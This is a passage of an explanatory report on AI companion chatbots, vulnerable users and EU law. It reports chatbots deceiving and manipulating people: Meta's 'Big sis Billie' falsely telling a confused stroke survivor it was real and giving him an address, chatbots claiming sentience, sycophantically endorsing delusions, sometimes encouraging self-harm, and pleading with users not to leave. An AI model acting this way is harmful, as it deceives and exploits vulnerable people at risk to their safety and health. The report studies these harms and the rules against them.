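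Wongbandue exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot with a young woman's persona. Meta had created the character itself, although users create most of the characters on its apps. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the whole exchange was about a thousand words long. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romance. It still told him that its feelings went "beyond just sisterly love". When he suggested that they wait and meet first, it offered to visit him that weekend.

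He asked the chatbot several times whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. Linda hid his phone, and his daughter Julie tried to talk him out of going. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

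The fall was an accident, but the transcript leaves little doubt about why he was making the journey. It also shows that his judgement still partly worked. He was suspicious enough to ask the right question, but he got a false answer, which Susser and colleagues would call deception. Julie thinks that without that answer he would probably not have believed that a woman was waiting for him.

A warning at the top of the screen said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type below the chatbot's name, and the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles appeared beside its picture. One specialist in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosure does much, since most people who use AI companions already know the companions are not human.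 Wongbandue was an exception, and an honest answer to his question would have helped him more than any label.

### What Meta's standards allowed

*GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Horwitz. It did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, and it did not require their replies to be accurate. For example, it allowed a chatbot to say that advanced colon cancer is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals.

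The standards also permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. In January 2026 the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026).

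Both changes protect people under 18. When Horwitz published his story, Meta had not changed the rules that let chatbots give adults false information and engage in romantic role play with them. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still proposing dates to a Reuters reporter, and Meta's characters often told the reporter they were real people.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, and Meta did not comment on that claim. These accounts do not establish whether the chatbot said "I'm REAL" because of a reward for engagement or because of its flirtatious persona, but Meta could have written a rule against such claims either way.

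### How different impairments matter

Memory loss makes it hard to learn from experience, so the woman with moderate dementia may hear each night's plea as new. But the feeling may remain after she forgets the words. Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. The patients remembered much less of the clips, but their emotions persisted after their memory of the cause had faded. If a plea works similarly, the woman could go to bed sad without knowing why. A companion app might have a weaker or stronger effect than the films used in the experiment.

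Wongbandue had trouble with a different ability, telling a simulated person from a real one. Someone can remember every message and still be wrong about who is sending them. His transcript shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to people who have dementia or have had a stroke.

Mania brings high energy, little sleep and impulsive decisions. A companion app is available at four in the morning, when friends who might object to an impulsive plan are asleep. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case is evidence about chatbots agreeing with false beliefs more than about impulsivity. Companies could check their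 own records for users whose spending and night-time use rise sharply together, but they would not know which of those users were manic.

For people with an intellectual disability, the evidence is only indirect. *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (Sigelman et al., 1981) found that they often answered yes to both of two contradictory questions. Later researchers attributed much of this to confusing questions and the wish to please an interviewer. A chatbot that asks "You'll stay a bit longer, won't you?" could get a yes for the same reasons. But a chatbot can also explain a bank letter in plain words, as many times as the reader likes, so these users could lose a lot if companies excluded them.

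### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so researchers can see what the chatbot replied as a delusion developed.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had been psychologically harmed. Many were recruited from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view in 78% of the cases they checked.

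The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. In 37.5%, they ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A declaration of love may keep someone talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to receive one, and the logs are not enough to separate these explanations.

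The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%. The researchers chose these users because something had gone badly wrong, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations.

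A chatbot that agrees too readily might mislead even a careful reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still make this user very confident in a false idea. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less common but does not prevent it.

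A chatbot can mislead someone using only true statements. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot mentions ten true facts, each twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, and leaves out all the facts that point the other way. If he assumes that the chatbot chose the facts impartially and that they are independent, his odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or a probability of about 91%. His logic is sound, but he was wrong to assume that the selection was impartial.

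The people who are harmed may also have been more vulnerable to begin with. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and way of using the chatbot combine with its sycophancy and false statements. This fits the cases but makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot use may have been prolonging his illness, or the illness may have been making him withdraw from other people.

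Carlbring and Andersson (2025) note in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving special messages through radio and television. The new element, in their view, is a fluent, responsive system that can seem personal or authoritative. This matters because a television presenter cannot answer a viewer who asks whether the message was meant for him. The review *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but this finding too rests on clinicians' impressions.

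### Whether newer models do better

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the chat logs of 18 harmed users to test AI models. They took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, gave each model the conversation ending with one of the user's messages, and scored its next reply. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86% of the scored cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%, and Grok 4.20, without its reasoning mode, did so in 70%.

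The drop from 86% overstates the progress because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, it scored only 50%. Against that fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 is still much better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse, at 64%. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer, and none of the models tested is still the latest.

Longer conversations weakened the safeguards, as they did in the tests of AI toys. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and adding 350 earlier messages raised that share to 41%. Those messages came from another chatbot, so a conversation with a newer model might never have reached that point. But the test left out the memory features of real products, which could weaken the safeguards further.

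Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and in that reasoning one of the Qwen models often justified a harmful reply as creative writing or role play. That justification would sometimes be correct. The line "I am alive through your love" could be harmless in a story, but it could also confirm what a psychotic user already believes.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. In February 2026, OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT weekly. The last column applies the paper's October 2025 rates to that number.

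| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows together would count some users more than once. The figures are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some people in any group of 900 million will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could change the estimates considerably.

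Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, a far larger share than OpenAI's attachment figure. But OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs such as an exclusive attachment that harms their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The woman who stays up two hours too late might never type anything that would put her in this group.

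OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% in these areas. In a set of hard test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran these tests itself, but GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval* point the same way. (University researchers led that study, with some funding from OpenAI and Google.)

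OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. It also announces a feature that will let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support. It gives no new estimates.

### Companion robots in dementia care

Machines can also comfort people with dementia. Much of the evidence concerns PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes or talks to it. It does not use a language model. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. One group spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, a second had the same seal with its robotic features switched off,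 and a third had their usual care.

In video recordings, residents given PARO, a robotic seal, showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. PARO did better than the switched-off seal only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation scale. The benefits were therefore modest, and some of them seem to come from having something soft to hold.

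We can learn little from these results about AI companions on phones. PARO does not speak, so it cannot claim to be lonely or ask anyone to stay, and each session had a fixed length. A talking companion might do more for someone who misses conversation, but it could also do harm in ways that PARO cannot.

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) objects even to the kind of comfort the seal gives. It argues that people need to be cared about, not just to feel that they are. A robot doesn't care about anyone, so someone who takes comfort in its affection is mistaken about something that matters to her life. The Sparrows think it is wrong to cause that mistake deliberately, even if she enjoys the result. They also worry that care homes under financial pressure would replace staff with robots, so residents would see fewer people.

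Russell Blackford's *Robots and reality* (2012) replies to an earlier version of the argument, about robot pets. He accepts that people should generally care about the truth, but thinks they may indulge in some harmless sentimentality, as they already do in many parts of life. An owner who talks fondly to a robot dog can still be honest and have a good grip on reality.

That reply works best for people who can stop pretending when they need to. The woman with moderate dementia may not be able to, and then she is mistaken rather than indulging herself. A better defence for her case comes from ordinary dementia care. If a resident asks every hour for her dead husband, a nurse may decide not to tell her each time that he has died. Such evasions are controversial, but people who defend them usually appeal to the resident's interests.

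The same test separates these cases. A resident who takes PARO for a live animal is calmer for fifteen minutes, and nobody uses her mistake to get anything from her. Big sis Billie's false claim led a confused man to go out at night. The app's plea relies on a mistake about loneliness to prolong a conversation, and the company may profit from that. Sparrow and Sparrow are right that all three cases involve a false belief, but the last two seem much worse. Their worry about staffing is harder to answer, because it depends on what care homes do with the money they save.

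### Why providers seldom know who is impaired

Companies rarely know a user's diagnosis, and some users have not been diagnosed. Wongbandue, for example, was still waiting for his screening. He had told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, so the company needed only to act on what he typed. Most users will not be so direct, and a company would have to infer impairment from signs such as repeated questions, garbled spelling or messages sent all night.

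OpenAI compares detecting psychosis or mania in users to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.07% of users are psychotic or manic, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 665 people and miss 35. It would also wrongly flag 9,993 people, about fifteen for every correct result. Raising the detector's threshold would avoid many of these false flags but miss more people who are ill.

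Software that tries to identify vulnerable users can do harm both by flagging people wrongly and by missing people who need protection. A chatbot might keep recommending a doctor to a novelist who writes about persecution, or give a childish version of the product to someone with cerebral palsy who types slowly and makes many mistakes. Yet a person with a well-organised delusion can write lucidly for weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss this build-up, but one that follows a user for weeks has to store much more of that user's private information.

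Such monitoring is intrusive even when it works. A record showing that a woman is probably developing dementia would be valuable to an insurer or a fraudster, and her app might have it before her doctor does. Age is easier to check, and China's rules for human-like AI services include provisions for older users, but age is a poor guide to who has these conditions, since most 80-year-olds do not have dementia and many people with psychosis are young.

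Some protections don't require a company to detect which users are vulnerable. It can stop its chatbots from claiming to be human, inviting users to meet them or pleading with users who say goodbye. Those three rules would have covered both Wongbandue and the woman with dementia. They would not cover delusions, where a chatbot does harm by agreeing with a particular belief. To avoid that, the chatbot has to judge what the user means, and it will sometimes be wrong.

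### The right to decide for oneself

Others have long decided where people with disabilities live, whom they love and how they spend their money, often to protect them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a response to this history. Under the article, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to use it.

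In a 2014 commentary, the UN committee that oversees the convention went further and said that states should replace systems in which a guardian decides for someone with systems that support the person in deciding. If nobody can establish what the person wants, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests. Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, object that this could leave people in a severe psychotic episode without treatment. Their concern also applies to chatbots, because a man in a manic episode may want a chatbot's encouragement and be horrified by it a month later.

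Under the committee's approach, a company should not exclude people because they have dementia or an intellectual disability. A man with Down's syndrome may want a romantic companion app for the same reasons as anyone else, and he may be tired of hearing that such apps are not for him. Disability advocates speak of the "dignity of risk", the idea that people's lives are diminished when others remove every danger. The police in New Jersey faced a version of this problem. They had no power to keep Wongbandue at home, and a law giving them that power would also let families confine many people who were only being unwise.

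But Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence in measures that concern legal capacity, and the committee lists deception and manipulation among the signs of such influence. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act's ban on exploiting disability also mention undue influence, according to EPR, a European network of disability services. Article 12's safeguards were not written with chatbots in mind, but their reasoning applies well to them. The chatbot's lie about being real did not respect Wongbandue's choice to travel, because it denied him the fact he had asked for in order to make that choice.

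Rules against such tactics therefore restrict autonomy much less than rules about who may use a product. A company could let adults who enjoy a clingy companion turn on the pleas, although a confused user might agree to them if the app asked at the right moment.

OpenAI's trusted contact feature is closer to what the committee means by support, because the user chooses the person. Someone with bipolar disorder could name his sister while he is well and say when the company should notify her. He has to be able to change his mind later, and a notification should not give a controlling relative access to everything he has written.

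The hardest disagreements will probably arise within families. Suppose a woman with dementia likes talking to her app, but her daughter wants to delete it because her mother sits up with it until one in the morning. Both the woman's enjoyment and her sleep matter. The daughter or a carer could first switch to a version that says goodnight without pleading with her to stay. If the woman then goes to bed at eleven, the pleading was keeping her up. If she still talks until one, the late nights are more likely to be her own choice, and her daughter has a weaker case for taking the app away.

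## The EU ban on AI that exploits age or disability

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability, but only if this changes the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The pleading bear and the companion app would probably meet some of these conditions. It would be much harder to prove that staying up to talk seriously harms the child or the woman with dementia. EU toy safety law also covers the bear and may be easier to use.

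### How the wording changed after 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In its announcement, the Commission said the Act would ban, for example, a toy with a voice assistant that encourages children to do dangerous things. The proposed ban would have protected groups vulnerable because of their age or a physical or mental disability. It would have applied only to systems that exploited them "in order to" distort their behaviour, and only if physical or psychological harm resulted or was likely.

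The European Parliament and the national governments then negotiated the text. According to the academic study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), Parliament made the most amendments and the most restrictive ones. By April 2023, the draft also protected individuals and people in a specific social or economic situation. The law firm Taylor Wessing reproduces that draft in its summary, *Prohibited AI practices* (2023).

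The final version, Article 5(1)(b), no longer requires that a system have the purpose of distorting behaviour. A system can break the law if it has that effect, which matters because training can produce a plea that nobody at the company intended. The law now also counts financial harm, but harm of any kind must now be significant.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. An authority that wants to enforce it must show four things:

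1. A company sold, supplied or used an AI system in the EU.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. This has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed official interpretation of these conditions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

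### Who counts as vulnerable

Anyone under 18 can qualify as vulnerable because of age. The European Commission says children find it harder to judge what is real and what intentions lie behind an AI system, and easily become attached to such systems. Older people can also qualify by age if their mental capacities have declined, even without dementia. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. The six-year-old therefore qualifies by age, and the woman with moderate dementia qualifies by disability and probably also by age.

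The susceptibility has to come from the person's age, disability or situation. An 80-year-old with no cognitive decline could not rely on her age alone. Someone who has a single short psychotic episode may also have difficulty meeting the "long-term" requirement, although someone with a lasting condition such as bipolar disorder would probably qualify.

The ban would not protect the woman's recently widowed daughter. The ban also covers people who are vulnerable because of a specific social or economic situation, which can include extreme poverty, migration status, heavy debt or temporary unemployment. But the European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it.

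Galli and Novelli argue for a broader reading. They think everyone who interacts with AI is vulnerable to some degree, depending on how the system works, and that "specific social situation" could include this vulnerability. Their reading would protect the daughter, but it would also make almost every chatbot user vulnerable, so the list of groups would no longer limit the ban. The Commission wants a narrow interpretation because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* argues that private lawsuits could help clarify the Act's idea of vulnerability, because judges would have to apply it to particular people.

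### Exploitation and changed behaviour

The European Commission interprets exploiting a vulnerability as making use of it "objectively" and in a harmful way, whether or not the company intends to. The Commission notes that AI systems may learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because people rate those techniques highly. It makes an exception for incidental behaviour, provided the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. A toy maker therefore could not defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote the plea.

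Exploitation is fairly easy to show for the bear because its maker sells it for small children and the plea works best on someone who believes a bear can be lonely.

The app is a harder case because it may send the same plea to every adult who says goodnight. The Commission says an app that disabled people find hard to use does not exploit them, because it does not target their disability. This app's maker could argue that its plea does not target dementia either. That defence would fail if the app had learned to plead more often with confused users, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to target gullible ones. An authority could check by sending the same goodbyes from two test accounts, one for a lucid user and one for a confused user.

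The effect on behaviour has to be substantial. The European Commission borrows its approach from consumer law, which requires only that a practice is likely to change people's decisions. The authority would normally consider how the average member of the targeted group would react, which for the bear means an average child of about six. It can consider how a particular person would react if the manipulation is highly personalised or especially affects a vulnerable group.

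In the invented example, the twenty extra minutes at a child's bedtime seem substantial, and the two hours of an old woman's night certainly do. But in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a needy plea kept adults talking only 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, which a company could reasonably call trivial. An authority would need evidence about children or people with dementia, and the best source would probably be the company's own records of what users did after the plea.

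### What counts as significant harm

The European Commission's example of a banned toy, much like the one from 2021, offers a child praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The likely injury to the child is obvious, as is the financial loss when an AI system targets older people with scams that exploit their reduced capacity.

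Another example, closer to the bear, is a game that studies how each child plays and gives out personalised, unpredictable rewards, so that the child keeps playing in the hope of another one. The Commission says this can lead to addiction-like behaviour, lost sleep, poor concentration and bad school results. It also describes an AI system that simulates human emotions with children, encourages an unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission warns that such a system can make children anxious and dependent.

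But the Commission also gives an example of an AI companion that is legal. Its human-like manner makes people use it more, but it does not otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The examples differ mainly in their consequences, so they are of limited help to a company that does not know how its product affects users over a year.

The Commission suggests judging whether harm is significant by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. A short-lived effect may not be significant if it happens once, but repeated effects may add up to significant harm.

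A child who stays up twenty minutes late once has not suffered significant harm. If she does it every night, she loses more than 120 hours a year, though it is still debatable whether that is significant harm. The case for significant harm is stronger for the woman, because she loses two hours a night, or 730 a year, and the Commission lists insomnia among the harms that addictive design can cause.

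The companies could cite the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no average effect on emotional or social health, but its results may not apply to young children or people with dementia. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach when the evidence about vulnerable people is uncertain, and says that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. This advice is hard to reconcile with its narrow interpretation of the bans. An authority would probably have a weak case if it could prove that a toy pleads but had no evidence of lost sleep, distress or dependence.

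### Linking the plea to the harm

The authority must also show that the plea plausibly keeps users up and that the late nights plausibly harm them. Harm that is reasonably likely is enough, so the authority does not have to wait until someone is ill. But the European Commission says a company is not responsible for outside causes it could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

The app's maker could argue that the woman's dementia keeps her up, since dementia often disturbs sleep. To test this, the app could plead with her on a random 30 of 60 nights and just say goodnight on the others. If she is still up after midnight on 24 of the 30 nights with a plea and 12 of the 30 without one, the plea accounts for about half of those 24 late nights. If the numbers are about the same, her illness or her own preference is a better explanation. The company could run this comparison across thousands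 of users, but her family would struggle to run it at all.

It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm. A company that tests how its chatbot says goodbye to simulated confused users, removes any pleas to stay and lets families set a bedtime has taken the kind of precautions the Commission recommends. It is in a worse position if it rewards long conversations and never checks how the chatbot prolongs them, particularly now that researchers have published experiments on these tactics.

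The AI Act did not cover the death of Thongbue Wongbandue because he lived in New Jersey, but in a similar EU case the harm would clearly be significant. His stroke had caused a lasting impairment, and the chatbot's claim to be real led him to set out for New York. Some kind of accident is surely foreseeable when a chatbot invites a man who has said he is confused to travel to a false address, although the company could say that it did not foresee a fall on the way to the train.

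### The broader ban on manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) is a separate ban that protects everyone, including the widowed daughter. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It has the same condition about significant harm, but the authority must also show that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this proof because, as the European Commission explains, age or disability already reduces that ability.

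If both bans might apply, the Commission looks at the main way the system works. It prefers Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets or aims to exploit a vulnerable group, and Article 5(1)(a) if the technique works on people regardless of such vulnerabilities. The bear would therefore probably come under Article 5(1)(b). An app that pleads with every user would come under Article 5(1)(a), although the authority could still consider the greater harm to a woman with dementia.

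The ban can cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, according to the Act's introductory notes, called recitals. In this respect, the law is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which covers only hidden influence. It could protect an adult who knows that his companion is software but still cannot bring himself to leave. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour.

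The plea may also be deceptive, since the bear is not lonely. Another part of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says this reduces the risk of deception but does not always remove it. For instance, a label on the box is little help to a six-year-old who can't read it.

Neither ban applies to lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open influence that gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A toy bear that asks, "It's bedtime. Would you like one short story first?" would be allowed. Informed consent also counts in the company's favour, so an adult could probably choose a clingy AI companion if the company explained what it does. Even subliminal techniques are legal if significant harm is unlikely. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses them to help people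 stop smoking, even though quitting may cause temporary discomfort.

### Who enforces the bans

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the law. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so the woman's daughter could complain on her mother's behalf, and so could a consumer group that had tested the bear.

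*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave more of this work to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities generally remain responsible for toys.

| Product | Who would enforce Article 5 |
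|---|---|
| A talking bear that uses another company's model | National authority |
| A separate companion app that uses another company's model | National authority |
| ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models | AI Office |
| Meta's AI characters on Instagram | AI Office |

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and order it to keep data. These powers could make it much easier to prove causation, because the records that show how users respond to a plea normally stay inside the company. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. A company under investigation can offer to change its product, and the office can make that promise binding and close the case. This might remove the pleas sooner than a long dispute over harm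 would.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. But for small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures. A toy maker with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a fine of at most €700,000, though it could lose more from an order to withdraw the toy from sale.

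The company that supplies the chatbot inside a toy also has responsibilities. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose AI systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to prohibit manipulative uses in their terms. OpenAI, for example, could not assume that FoloToy alone was responsible for how Kumma behaved.

### The 2026 additions to Article 5

The Digital Omnibus left both bans unchanged but added two more to Article 5. One covers AI systems that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that create child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

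Neither of the newer bans deals with emotional dependence or pleas to stay, but they avoid the main difficulties with the older bans. They prohibit specific outputs, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that significant harm followed. A provider breaks the rules if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatably produce it and lacks adequate safeguards.

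A ban on AI products that plead with children who say goodbye could take the same form, either in the AI Act or in the EU's planned rules on addictive design. An authority could then test a toy by saying goodbye to it a few hundred times. But a plea is much harder to define than sexual abuse material. Lawmakers would have to decide whether "I'll miss you" is manipulation or ordinary politeness, and toy makers might switch to tactics the rule did not cover.

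### High-risk rules for AI toys

Toys that the bans don't cover may still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, using suitable data and arranging human oversight. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains that toy safety law is one of the product laws that can make a system high-risk. An AI toy is high-risk if the law requires an independent body to assess the toy and the AI is either the toy itself or a safety component of it. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid the independent assessment by following official standards, but the toy is still classified as high-risk.

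It is hard to say whether a chatbot in a toy is a safety component. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the term covers AI meant to prevent risks to health or safety, and AI whose failure would endanger people. It excludes AI used only for convenience or user assistance, unless a failure would be dangerous. The law blog datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission would not count AI that recommends music in a connected toy as a safety component.

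A filter that stops a toy bear from explaining how to light matches seems to qualify as a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injury. The chatbot itself may also qualify, because such an explanation could cause a fire. The argument is harder to make for a bear that says it is lonely, because the software may be working as its maker intended. But if the toy is high-risk for some other reason, its maker would have to manage the system's risks before selling it, and could discover the bear's pleas of loneliness while doing so.

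These requirements will not apply to toys until 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. Even then, a manufacturer can keep selling a toy already on the EU market if it does not significantly change the AI system's design. A toy bear that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but the amendments do not specifically say so.

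### Mental health in the Toy Safety Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new Toy Safety Regulation, replaces a directive from 2009. Manufacturers can still sell toys that meet the older rules during a transition period. The new law covers products for play by children under 14, judged by what a parent could reasonably assume from the product itself. A talking teddy bear would therefore probably count as a toy even if its online listing gave the age range as 16 to 18.

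The regulation sets no specific safety requirements for AI and leaves its hazards to the AI Act, which could create a gap. If a toy bear's chatbot is not a safety component and nobody can prove significant harm, neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor its ban on exploitation would stop the bear from pleading with a child.

But every toy must also meet a general requirement not to endanger the safety or health of its users, taking into account how children behave. Before selling a toy that contains AI, the manufacturer must assess its hazards with children's particular vulnerabilities in mind. According to a recital, the assessment of connected toys should include risks to mental health where appropriate. Authorities can act against a toy that poses a risk even if it meets all the specific requirements.

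For the bear, this may be a better route than the AI Act's ban. The authority would have to show a risk to the child's health, but not that the toy exploited her age or that the harm would be "significant". The authority's main difficulty would be that only the recital mentions mental health. The binding requirement refers only to "safety or health", so a manufacturer could argue that it covers injuries and illness but not a child's attachment to a toy. A court could use the recital to interpret the requirement more broadly.

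The woman with dementia would gain nothing from this interpretation, because a companion app for adults is not a toy.

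## EU consumer law and the proposed rules on addictive design

EU consumer law covers both AI toys and companion apps. To enforce it, an authority must show that a company unfairly influenced a decision someone made as a consumer, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. This test fits products that plead with users not to leave better than the AI Act's ban does, but the main directive dates from 2005, before toys could hold a conversation. In autumn 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws that would deal with such products more directly. The KIDS Act would protect children online, and the Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive for consumers of all ages. The European Parliament and national governments can still change both proposals.

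### What the 2005 directive forbids

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to whatever a company does in promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, including after the sale. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, calls the directive a "safety net" because it sets minimum requirements for every sector. An authority usually applies the directive's most specific rules first and its most general rule last.

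The most specific rules are a blacklist of practices that are unfair regardless of their effect. Several of these practices resemble the bear's plea. A seller may not tell a customer that his job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy, or ignore her when she asks him to leave her home. Advertisements may not directly urge children to buy something or to pester their parents for it. But the bear's plea differs from these practices because it asks for time rather than money and appeals to loneliness rather than a threatened livelihood. Miko 3's on-screen suggestion of a Disney feature that required a paid subscription is closer to what the rule on children prohibits, though showing a child an option may not count as directly urging her to buy it.

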